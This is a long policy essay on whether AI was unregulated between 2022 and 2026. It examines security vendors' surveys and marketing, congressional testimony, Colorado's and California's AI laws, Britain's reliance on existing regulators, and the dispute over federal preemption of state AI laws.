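| ExtraHop | Network monitoring | Over 1,200 IT and security leaders in several countries, autumn 2023 | 60% for mandatory rules, 30% for voluntary standards |
| Trellix | Security software | 500 security chiefs at US and Canadian organisations with at least 1,000 staff, March and April 2024 | 99.8% for more regulation; 92% saw a risk in using generative AI without clear rules |
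| Collibra | Data governance software | 300 American specialists in data management, privacy and AI | Three-quarters for federal and state rules |

Opinion polls rarely produce agreement as high as Trellix's 99.8 per cent, or 499 people out of 500. The figure probably came from a list of areas in which respondents could ask for more regulation, since Trellix reports that 55 per cent chose data privacy and protection. Anyone who ticked a single box on such a list would count as wanting more regulation.

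Other answers show that these executives believed they were subject to legal rules. Ninety-seven per cent were concerned about shifting AI regulations, and 31 per cent listed regulatory compliance as a risk of their own organisation's use of generative AI.

Trellix recommended more funding for security products, including extended detection and response, which it sells. It also wanted rules that applied across industries, so that technology companies could develop products for a global market. But it called for a federal privacy law as well, and the lack of one was a real gap in American legal coverage. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, helped to launch the report. In Trellix's *92% of CISOs Question the Future of Their Role* (2024), the centre's James Lewis described the security chiefs as "asking policymakers for greater regulation", though they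 had answered a vendor's questionnaire rather than petitioned a legislature.

A sponsored survey could also be based on the premise that regulation existed. The *First Annual Generative AI Study* (2024), conducted in the third quarter of 2023, asked over 400 business and security professionals how well they understood current regulation. Business leaders made up 47 per cent of the sample and cybersecurity professionals 53 per cent.

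### The wild west

Alastair Paterson, chief executive of Harmonic Security, wrote in late 2023 that there was "something of a 'wild west' for generative AI at the moment". Harmonic helps companies control what employees share with AI tools. In BetaNews' *ChatGPT one year on*, Paterson counted some 9,600 generative AI apps on the market and said many of the popular ones did not meet basic security standards or explain what they did with data. He warned that companies using them risked breaching the GDPR, HIPAA (the American law on medical records) and PCI (the payment card industry's security standard, which is not a law).

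These statements don't contradict each other, because they describe different parties. Suppose an accountant uploads a client's payroll file to an app that writes annual reports. Paterson's wild west is the market of app makers, and his warning is for the accountant's employer, which has to protect the payroll data no matter who made the app. The phrase is still misleading as a description of the law, because the GDPR also binds app makers that serve Europeans. It is a fair description of how carefully many app makers followed the law, if Paterson's assessment of them was right. He suggested that companies could partly automate the vetting of apps "with help from security providers", and his own company was a security provider.

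Adam Everspaugh, an adviser to the password management company Keeper Security, argued nearly the opposite. His article in TechRadar's *Generative AI* ran under the headline "security risks and lack of regulations", which an editor may have written. It does not review any existing law. Everspaugh argues that nobody can legislate the use and development of generative AI, because researchers abroad would not have to obey and those at home could rename their models to avoid a ban. He wrote this more than a year after ChatGPT's release, when China had been enforcing rules on generative AI for months. His objections apply better to the Future of Life Institute's proposed pause on research than to regulation as a whole.

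Keeper gained from readers who thought the law could not protect them, since the article also warned that AI would help criminals guess weak passwords. A new AI law would have brought the company no obvious benefit.

Other vendors made the claim more carefully, or less consistently. Portnox, which sells products that control access to company networks, wrote in 2023 of people who preferred a "wild-west style AI landscape" and called for independent audits and mandatory disclosure of breaches. The same article reported the argument that existing law was sufficient and described what the EU, the United States, Britain and China were doing. Arctic Wolf's *AI Genie Is Out of the Bottle* opposed a pause in development but did not want private companies to develop AI as a "fully unregulated" technology. ISACA's *Filling AI's Cybersecurity Best Practice Gap*, published in 2024 by a professional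 body for IT auditors and security managers, made the narrower claim that some uses of AI were "effectively unregulated". It gave deepfakes, autonomous weapons and predictive policing as examples that current law might not fully cover.

Kaspersky, a large security company, sided with regulators on one point. Its *With ChatGPT's vast innovative potential, regulators must take care* recommended "technology-blind" policy that would treat related technologies alike, and described Japan as regulating AI through several laws. It also recommended partnerships between governments and private security experts, which would have suited Kaspersky. Evidently, a vendor could benefit commercially from pointing to general law as well as from pointing to the lack of a dedicated AI law.

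### Protect AI before Congress

Protect AI, a start-up founded in 2022, sold tools for finding security flaws in AI systems. Its chief executive, Ian Swanson, testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 12 December 2023 that the makers and users of AI "should be required to see, know, and manage their AI risk" (Swanson (2023), in *Considering DHS' and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence*).

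This was his company's slogan. In a July press release about its funding, Protect AI had promised customers "the ability to see, know and manage their ML [machine learning] environments". SiliconANGLE repeated the wording in its news report *AI and machine learning cybersecurity startup Protect AI raises $35M* (2023). The company's product brochure, *The Platform for AI and ML Security*, also uses the three verbs.

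Swanson's specific recommendations are better evidence of self-interest than the slogan. He asked the government to help create a standard for a machine learning bill of materials, a list of the data, algorithms and training processes that go into a system. Protect AI's main product, Radar, generated such lists. He also asked Congress to expand a bill on bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who report security flaws, to cover all AI assets. Protect AI's brochure advertises a bug bounty platform for AI. Finally, he recommended that officials keep listening to technology start-ups.

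He introduced himself as the head of a company that sold AI security, so the subcommittee could allow for his interest. Software companies already used bills of materials, and extending them to AI was sensible. Someone who starts a company because he thinks a problem is serious will naturally recommend his own solution to Congress.

Swanson did not tell the subcommittee that AI was unregulated. He advised companies to prepare to "meet existing and future regulatory requirements". After the hearing, Protect AI told customers that "more AI regulation is imminent", and its brochure offered to keep them compliant. SecurityWeek's *Protect AI Raises $35 Million to Protect Machine Learning and AI Assets* listed regulatory fines among the dangers of a compromised system. Fines would not frighten customers who had been told that no law applies, so the best message for a vendor selling compliance is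 that rules exist, are hard to follow and will increase.

Vendors were also subject to the law. By the end of 2024, the FTC had charged Evolv and IntelliVision, which sold physical security products, over their claims about their AI.

### What security specialists said about the law

Musser and colleagues published their report on attacks against AI systems in April 2023, before most of these vendors' statements. The participants in their 2022 workshop had considered how the law applied to AI in more detail than the vendors later did. The report lists criminal law, consumer protection, privacy, civil rights, contract, negligence, product liability and the SEC's disclosure rules as relevant to AI. But it also found that "almost no cases ever yield a clear ruling on liability for security failings".

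Suppose a shop buys an AI system to detect fraudulent orders, and criminals discover that a small change to an order makes the system accept it. The shop loses $200,000 and wants the vendor to pay. The contract probably disclaims any warranty that the system will work. A negligence claim may fail under the economic loss rule, which generally bars such claims for purely financial losses. If the criminals also steal customers' details, a federal court may hold that the customers lack standing to sue until someone misuses the information. These doctrines all predate AI, and together they leave judges few cases to decide on the merits.

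The FTC could act against the vendor, as it had against companies with careless data security, but Musser and colleagues considered its authority uncertain. The main federal anti-hacking statute may not cover some of these attacks either, because much of it depends on whether someone gained access to a computer without permission, and a person who fools a fraud detector with an ordinary order may not have done so. Musser and colleagues nevertheless suggested that other laws probably make such attacks illegal. These flaws are also harder to fix than those in ordinary software, because the vendor may have to retrain the model, which can make it less accurate.

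The vendors therefore had a better case on security than on discrimination or false advertising. The law applied to insecure AI, but a manager who asked what it required would have received a vague answer. The government was partly to blame, because a 2019 executive order had told federal agencies to document their authority over AI, and many didn't respond or gave superficial answers.

The workshop's participants thought it was too early for comprehensive legislation on liability for these flaws, because they did not yet understand the law well enough to tell whether it needed major changes. The report's authors included employees of Microsoft and Nvidia and a partner in a law firm that specialised in AI, and an OpenAI policy official attended the workshop. Companies that build AI have reason to oppose new liability, and complicated existing law does not hurt lawyers who advise on AI. But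 the authors also included government and university researchers, and they named specific statutes and doctrines that readers could check, whereas an advertisement about the wild west gives readers no such specifics.

### Interests on the other side, and the missing count

Those who denied that AI was unregulated also had something to gain. Bedoya and Khan ran an agency that wanted more money and respect for its authority. Skadden, which told company directors that the law almost certainly covered their use of AI, sells advice on complying with it. NetChoice's members hoped to avoid new statutes. Self-interest helps explain what people emphasised, such as why a company that sold monitoring tools pointed out how few organisations had bought them, but it doesn't show that their statements about the law were wrong.

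Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of who called AI unregulated between 2022 and 2024. Examples show that all these groups used the framing in some form, but not which group used it most or whether vendors were more prone to it than senators. Finding out would require collecting speeches, news articles and company publications from fixed dates, including statements that AI was already regulated, and having two people independently record who was speaking and what they meant.

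A search for "unregulated" would miss Russell's comparison to sandwich shops and Paterson's reference to the wild west, and it would include every article that used the word to deny the claim. Counting the results would also be a poor measure of influence. Security companies publish marketing articles all the time, so they might well have the most results, but a single remark by Altman in the Senate probably reached more people than all of ExtraHop's press releases.

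## How the claim shaped lawmaking

Members of Congress and state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2023 and 2024, but Altman's testimony and Russell's speeches did not necessarily influence the bills that followed them. The EU had published a draft of its AI Act in April 2021, and New York City's council passed its audit law that November, a year before ChatGPT's release. Sponsors' and opponents' written statements about existing law are better evidence of influence than the order of events.

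### The Senate forums and the licensing framework

According to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), Schumer thought committee hearings, the Senate's usual method, were not enough for AI. In the autumn of 2023 he and three other senators held nine forums with more than 150 experts, including Tegmark. The four published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group.

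In its May 2024 roadmap, the Senate AI Working Group wrote that existing laws, including those on consumer protection and civil rights, "need to consistently and effectively apply to AI systems". It did not conclude that AI was unregulated. The group thought an opaque system might be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how it works, which was roughly the CFPB's position on credit refusals. It asked committees to look for gaps in existing law and to make sure regulators could get the information they needed to enforce it. This was closer to Bedoya's view than to Tegmark's.

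The senators wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, about 75 times the FTC's budget. Their spending priorities included research, chips, local election offices and the bureau that enforces export controls, but not the FTC or the EEOC. The Future of Life Institute replied that companies were still racing ahead "without meaningful guardrails or oversight". A critic quoted by Tech Policy Press complained that the senators had not even called for AI companies to comply with existing intellectual property law.

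Blumenthal and Hawley had made a stronger case for new law in September 2023. Their one-page framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would license developers only if they had programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. On liability, though, they assumed some law already applied. "Where existing laws are insufficient to address new harms created by A.I.", they wrote, Congress should let enforcers and victims take companies to court. Their examples of such harms were sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated images of child abuse, and election interference.

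Understanding AI noted that the licensing idea matched what witnesses had recommended at the May hearing, so Altman's influence is easier to trace here than almost anywhere else. The idea did not become law. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley did not introduce a bill on evaluating advanced AI until two years after the framework, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Congress did act on one of their narrower examples with the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

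### Colorado's act and its replacement

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, covered AI that helps make important decisions about things such as jobs, loans and housing. Deployers had to adopt risk management policies, review their systems for discrimination every year, tell people when AI was making such a decision and offer an appeal, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7.

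Supporters said Colorado needed its AI act because there were no nationwide laws on AI's potential threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). No nationwide law dealt specifically with AI, but general laws already covered AI discrimination in hiring, lending and housing. That made discrimination an odd subject for the first broad state AI statute.

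The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked Polis to veto the bill and wrote that "Existing laws and regulations already cover many AI activities". It complained that nobody had done a comprehensive analysis of the gaps before legislators introduced the bill. Asking for that analysis was reasonable, but the Chamber did not name any statute in its letter that would have done the same job as the bill. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association called the process "rushed".

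Polis signed Colorado's AI bill "with reservations" and misdescribed existing law when he explained them. According to Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024), he wrote that anti-discrimination laws "generally focus on prohibiting intentional discriminatory conduct" and that the bill departed from this by regulating results regardless of intent. But federal law on hiring has covered unintended effects since 1971, and housing law covers them too. He had a better point when he questioned the effect of a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI, because a firm could then face different rules for the same rejection depending on whether a manager or a program made it.

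Not every company preferred the old law. Workday helped craft a similar bill in Connecticut, which failed that year, while defending itself against Title VII claims in Mobley. It may well have preferred a statute that set out its duties to years of litigation over whether it was an agent, but that is a guess.

The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement while a lawsuit was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which had passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote in May that the replacement's duties would start on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delayed them.

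The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and concentrates on information. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, whose hiring program passed women at half the rate of men, is in Denver. From January:

- The vendor must give the firm documentation on the program's intended uses, training data and known limitations.
- The firm must tell applicants that it uses the program.
- Within 30 days of rejecting a woman, it must explain in plain language what part the program played.
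- She can ask to correct false data about her and to have a person reconsider the decision.

She still would not learn the pass rates for men and women, so disparate impact would remain hard to prove. But she would know that software was involved, which the iTutorGroup applicant found out only by applying twice. The law also reaches more employers than New York City's does. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that it covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, while New York's rules largely exempt tools whose scores do not outweigh all other factors.

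The replacement creates no new right to sue, but it sets out how developers and deployers share fault in suits under existing discrimination law. Colorado ended up with a dedicated law that leaves the ban on discrimination to general law and tries to make that ban easier to use. Arnold and Musser had recommended a similar approach in 2023. Businesses have kept objecting. In October 2026, several industry groups told the attorney general that the draft rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

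### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 dealt with the largest models, where the claim that AI was unregulated was strongest. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, wanted developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to switch their models off. The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener told the broadcaster KQED that the bill concerned things people were already trying to do, such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon. Both are already crimes, and he was asking what developers owed the public if their models made them easier to commit.

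After the veto on 29 September 2024, Wiener said that the companies "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. This was accurate for model safety, because Biden's executive order was still in force but required only reports. It would not have been accurate for training data, over which authors were already suing.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though he thought existing law was not enough. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected to the bill's scope. It covered models based on their cost and the computation used to train them, so it would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions and missed smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He feared this would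 give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

Newsom's objection to computing thresholds did not last. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill on the subject, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to be able to shut a model down. These milder duties probably mattered more to Newsom than the threshold did. SB 53 is the clearest example of a dedicated law that grew out of the complaint that nobody regulated powerful models.

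### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The British government started from the premise that AI was already regulated. Its white paper of 29 March 2023 proposed no AI regulator and, at first, no AI statute. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. Ministers said they might later legally require regulators to have regard to the principles.

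The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, reviewed the plan in July 2023 and found that no regulator was clearly responsible for AI in large parts of the economy. No regulator monitored recruitment and employment comprehensively. An uneven collection of bodies oversaw schools and the police, and central government's uses of AI, such as in administering benefits, often had no direct regulator.

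If a shop in Leeds used the same hiring program, the Equality Act 2010 would forbid its unequal effects unless the shop could justify them. A rejected woman could go to an employment tribunal, but no inspector would check the program beforehand. The institute called such areas unregulated or only partly regulated, meaning that they lacked a regulator, and its evidence is more about enforcement than about whether the law applied. The government's response of February 2024 set aside £10 million to help regulators build expertise in AI and almost £90 million for research centres.

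### Whether the proposals fitted the harms

Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 picked the wrong models was an instance of a more general problem. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, had described it a year earlier in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. The title refers to the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people actually have. Guha and colleagues thought that lawmakers had a similar difficulty with rules. A rule can fail to reduce the harm that prompted it, which they call regulatory mismatch, or serve one aim at the expense of another, which they call value conflict. They examined four popular proposals in the United States.

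| Proposal | What it requires | Example | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Telling the public about a system | Public lists of the AI that agencies use | The information may be impossible to collect or verify |
| Registration | Telling the government about a system | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | The criteria for registering may not match the risk |
| Licensing | Meeting conditions before building or releasing a system | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | No standard suits every use, and the rules may protect the biggest companies |
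| Auditing | Having someone check a system against a standard | New York City's audit law | Auditors lack agreed criteria and may not be independent |

The essay's main example of mismatch is biological weapons. In 2023, a widely reported MIT study found that students without scientific training could, within an hour, get a chatbot to suggest pandemic viruses and ways to obtain them. Some people then proposed restricting or licensing large language models. Guha and colleagues replied that Wikipedia offered substantially similar pointers, and that much smaller models could also be dangerous, including one that had generated 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours.

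They looked instead for the step at which a criminal needs something physical. Making biological weapons is already illegal, but some companies that make DNA to order do not belong to the consortium whose members screen their orders. Investigating those companies would hinder terrorists whether they used a chatbot or a library. Understanding AI had reached the same view that September and preferred stricter rules for biology laboratories.

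The argument is strong for physical bottlenecks but has weakened for the models themselves. The comparison with Wikipedia applied to the chatbots of 2023, which mostly repeated published material, but today's models can do much more. Ordinary reform also needs legislation. Requiring every DNA company to screen its orders would take a new law, even if that law never mentioned AI, so the essay does not support the view that Congress had nothing to do.

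Hiring shows both kinds of failure. To satisfy the four-fifths rule, companies commonly remove any factor that correlates closely with sex or race. If that factor is also the best predictor of job performance, the program becomes less accurate and arguably less fair. Guha and colleagues also thought the demand for audits pointed to an old weakness in discrimination law. An applicant can hardly propose a less discriminatory method when she cannot inspect the program. An audit rule could require employers to document the alternatives. Congress could also change who has to prove what in all such cases, whether or not the employer used AI.

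Guha and colleagues also opposed a new AI agency, because at least eight federal agencies already had some authority over AI and a new one would have to absorb those powers or coordinate with all of them. It would also have struggled to find staff, since fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs entered government in 2022. Existing agencies face the same shortage, which is a reason to pay for experts wherever they work. Guha and colleagues did recommend some dedicated AI rules, namely compulsory and voluntary incident reporting and an oversight body for private auditors, similar to the one that inspects accounting firms. Their essay is best read as a case for checking the ordinary law first, as the Chamber of Commerce had asked Colorado to do and the Senate working group had asked Senate committees to do.

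### The argument changes sides

Bedoya and Khan had told companies that existing law covered AI. In 2025 the same argument became a reason to stop states from passing AI laws. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. It exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

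The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended a ban on state and local AI laws by arguing that AI's legal environment was "far from the Wild West". It said that people who feared a gap had overlooked the laws on fraud, discrimination and professional conduct that would remain. Cato was right about those laws, but the ban would have blocked others. Under the House bill, a firm in New York City would have escaped the city's AI audit law but still been subject to Title VII, and Illinois could still have enforced its biometric law, which does not depend on AI.

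The defence depended on somebody enforcing the general law that remained. Cato's article quotes Khan's line that there is no AI exemption but credits it to Rohit Chopra, who had lost his job as head of the CFPB by the time the article appeared. By then, federal agencies had also withdrawn much of their guidance on AI and were abandoning disparate impact. Cato also recommended sandboxes, in which regulators suspend some requirements for a company, usually for a limited time, and saw them as a possible step towards wider deregulation. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with relying on general law as the safeguard.

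ACT | The App Association's *Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications* is more careful than Thierer's 2023 inventory. Thierer mostly listed what agencies were doing, while ACT lists statutes and explains what each requires. ACT, a trade group for app makers that favours federal rules over state ones, invited comments on the paper until January 2026. It concludes that AI is "generally within the scope of established legal frameworks", which holds for most of its examples, though ACT acknowledges that how copyright applies to training is unsettled. The footnotes cite CFPB guidance that the bureau had already withdrawn. The withdrawal does not change whether existing law covers AI, but it matters considerably to borrowers who hope the bureau will act.

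ACT also cites the Massachusetts attorney general's advisory of April 2024. Oregon's attorney general issued similar guidance that December, as did New Jersey's and California's in January 2025. All four told companies that the state's general laws covered AI. Yet in May 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, joined 39 colleagues from both parties in a letter warning Congress that the ban would leave Americans entirely unprotected from AI's potential harms. Campbell's own advisory shows that this was an exaggeration. The letter made a stronger case when it listed problems that states had recently passed laws on, such as sexual deepfakes and fake videos meant to mislead voters, because general law deals with those badly.

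On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the removal. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians' voices from AI imitation, and she argued that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed federal ones. Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost.

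Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's act for criticism, but its main complaint was that companies faced fifty different sets of rules, an argument that would hold even if existing law had covered nothing. It also directed the FTC to explain when Section 5's ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. The administration hoped to use Section 5, which Bedoya had cited as proof that AI was regulated, to remove state AI rules.

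An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. The White House sent Congress a proposal in March 2026, but according to GLACIS, a compliance vendor, neither Congress nor any court had overridden state AI law by June. Colorado's legislators repealed their own act, although the lawsuit and pressure from Washington may have hurried them.

California's new rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, show how hard a ban would be to draft. They regulate software that replaces human judgement in hiring and lending, but the state made them under its general privacy law. Under a ban, a court would have to decide whether they were AI rules or privacy rules.

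Lawyers who advise companies have told clients not to wait for the outcome. In Bloomberg Government's *Businesses Already Face AI Compliance Issues With Existing Laws* (2025), Teddy Nemeroff and Veronica Glick wrote that AI's wild west "isn't about the absence of regulation" and blamed companies that rush to use powerful tools without working out how the law applies.

### Faster laws or weaker enforcement

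If the claim that AI was unregulated sped up AI-specific laws, it did so in the states. Congress heard the claim more prominently than any other legislature but passed no general AI statute. Colorado's sponsors used a version of it and passed an act that was never enforced, and Wiener's version eventually contributed to California's SB 53. Even in the states, other causes are at least as plausible. ChatGPT drew voters' and legislators' attention to AI regardless of what anyone said about the law, and Colorado's act resembled both the draft EU AI Act and Connecticut's bill. In Congress, complaints about particular gaps, such as sexual deepfakes, fared better than the general claim.

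Some evidence suggests that the claim drew money away from enforcement. Senators spent months on licensing and research, and the FTC's budget stayed far below what it had requested. But people who denied the claim did not usually ask for more enforcement either. Thierer thought the government already had plenty of staff, and Ferguson wanted a smaller FTC. Even the British government, which built its whole policy on existing regulators, gave them only £10 million, about a ninth of what it gave the research centres. Legislators in both countries probably neglected enforcement for older reasons, since regulators' budgets win few votes and many businesses prefer them small.
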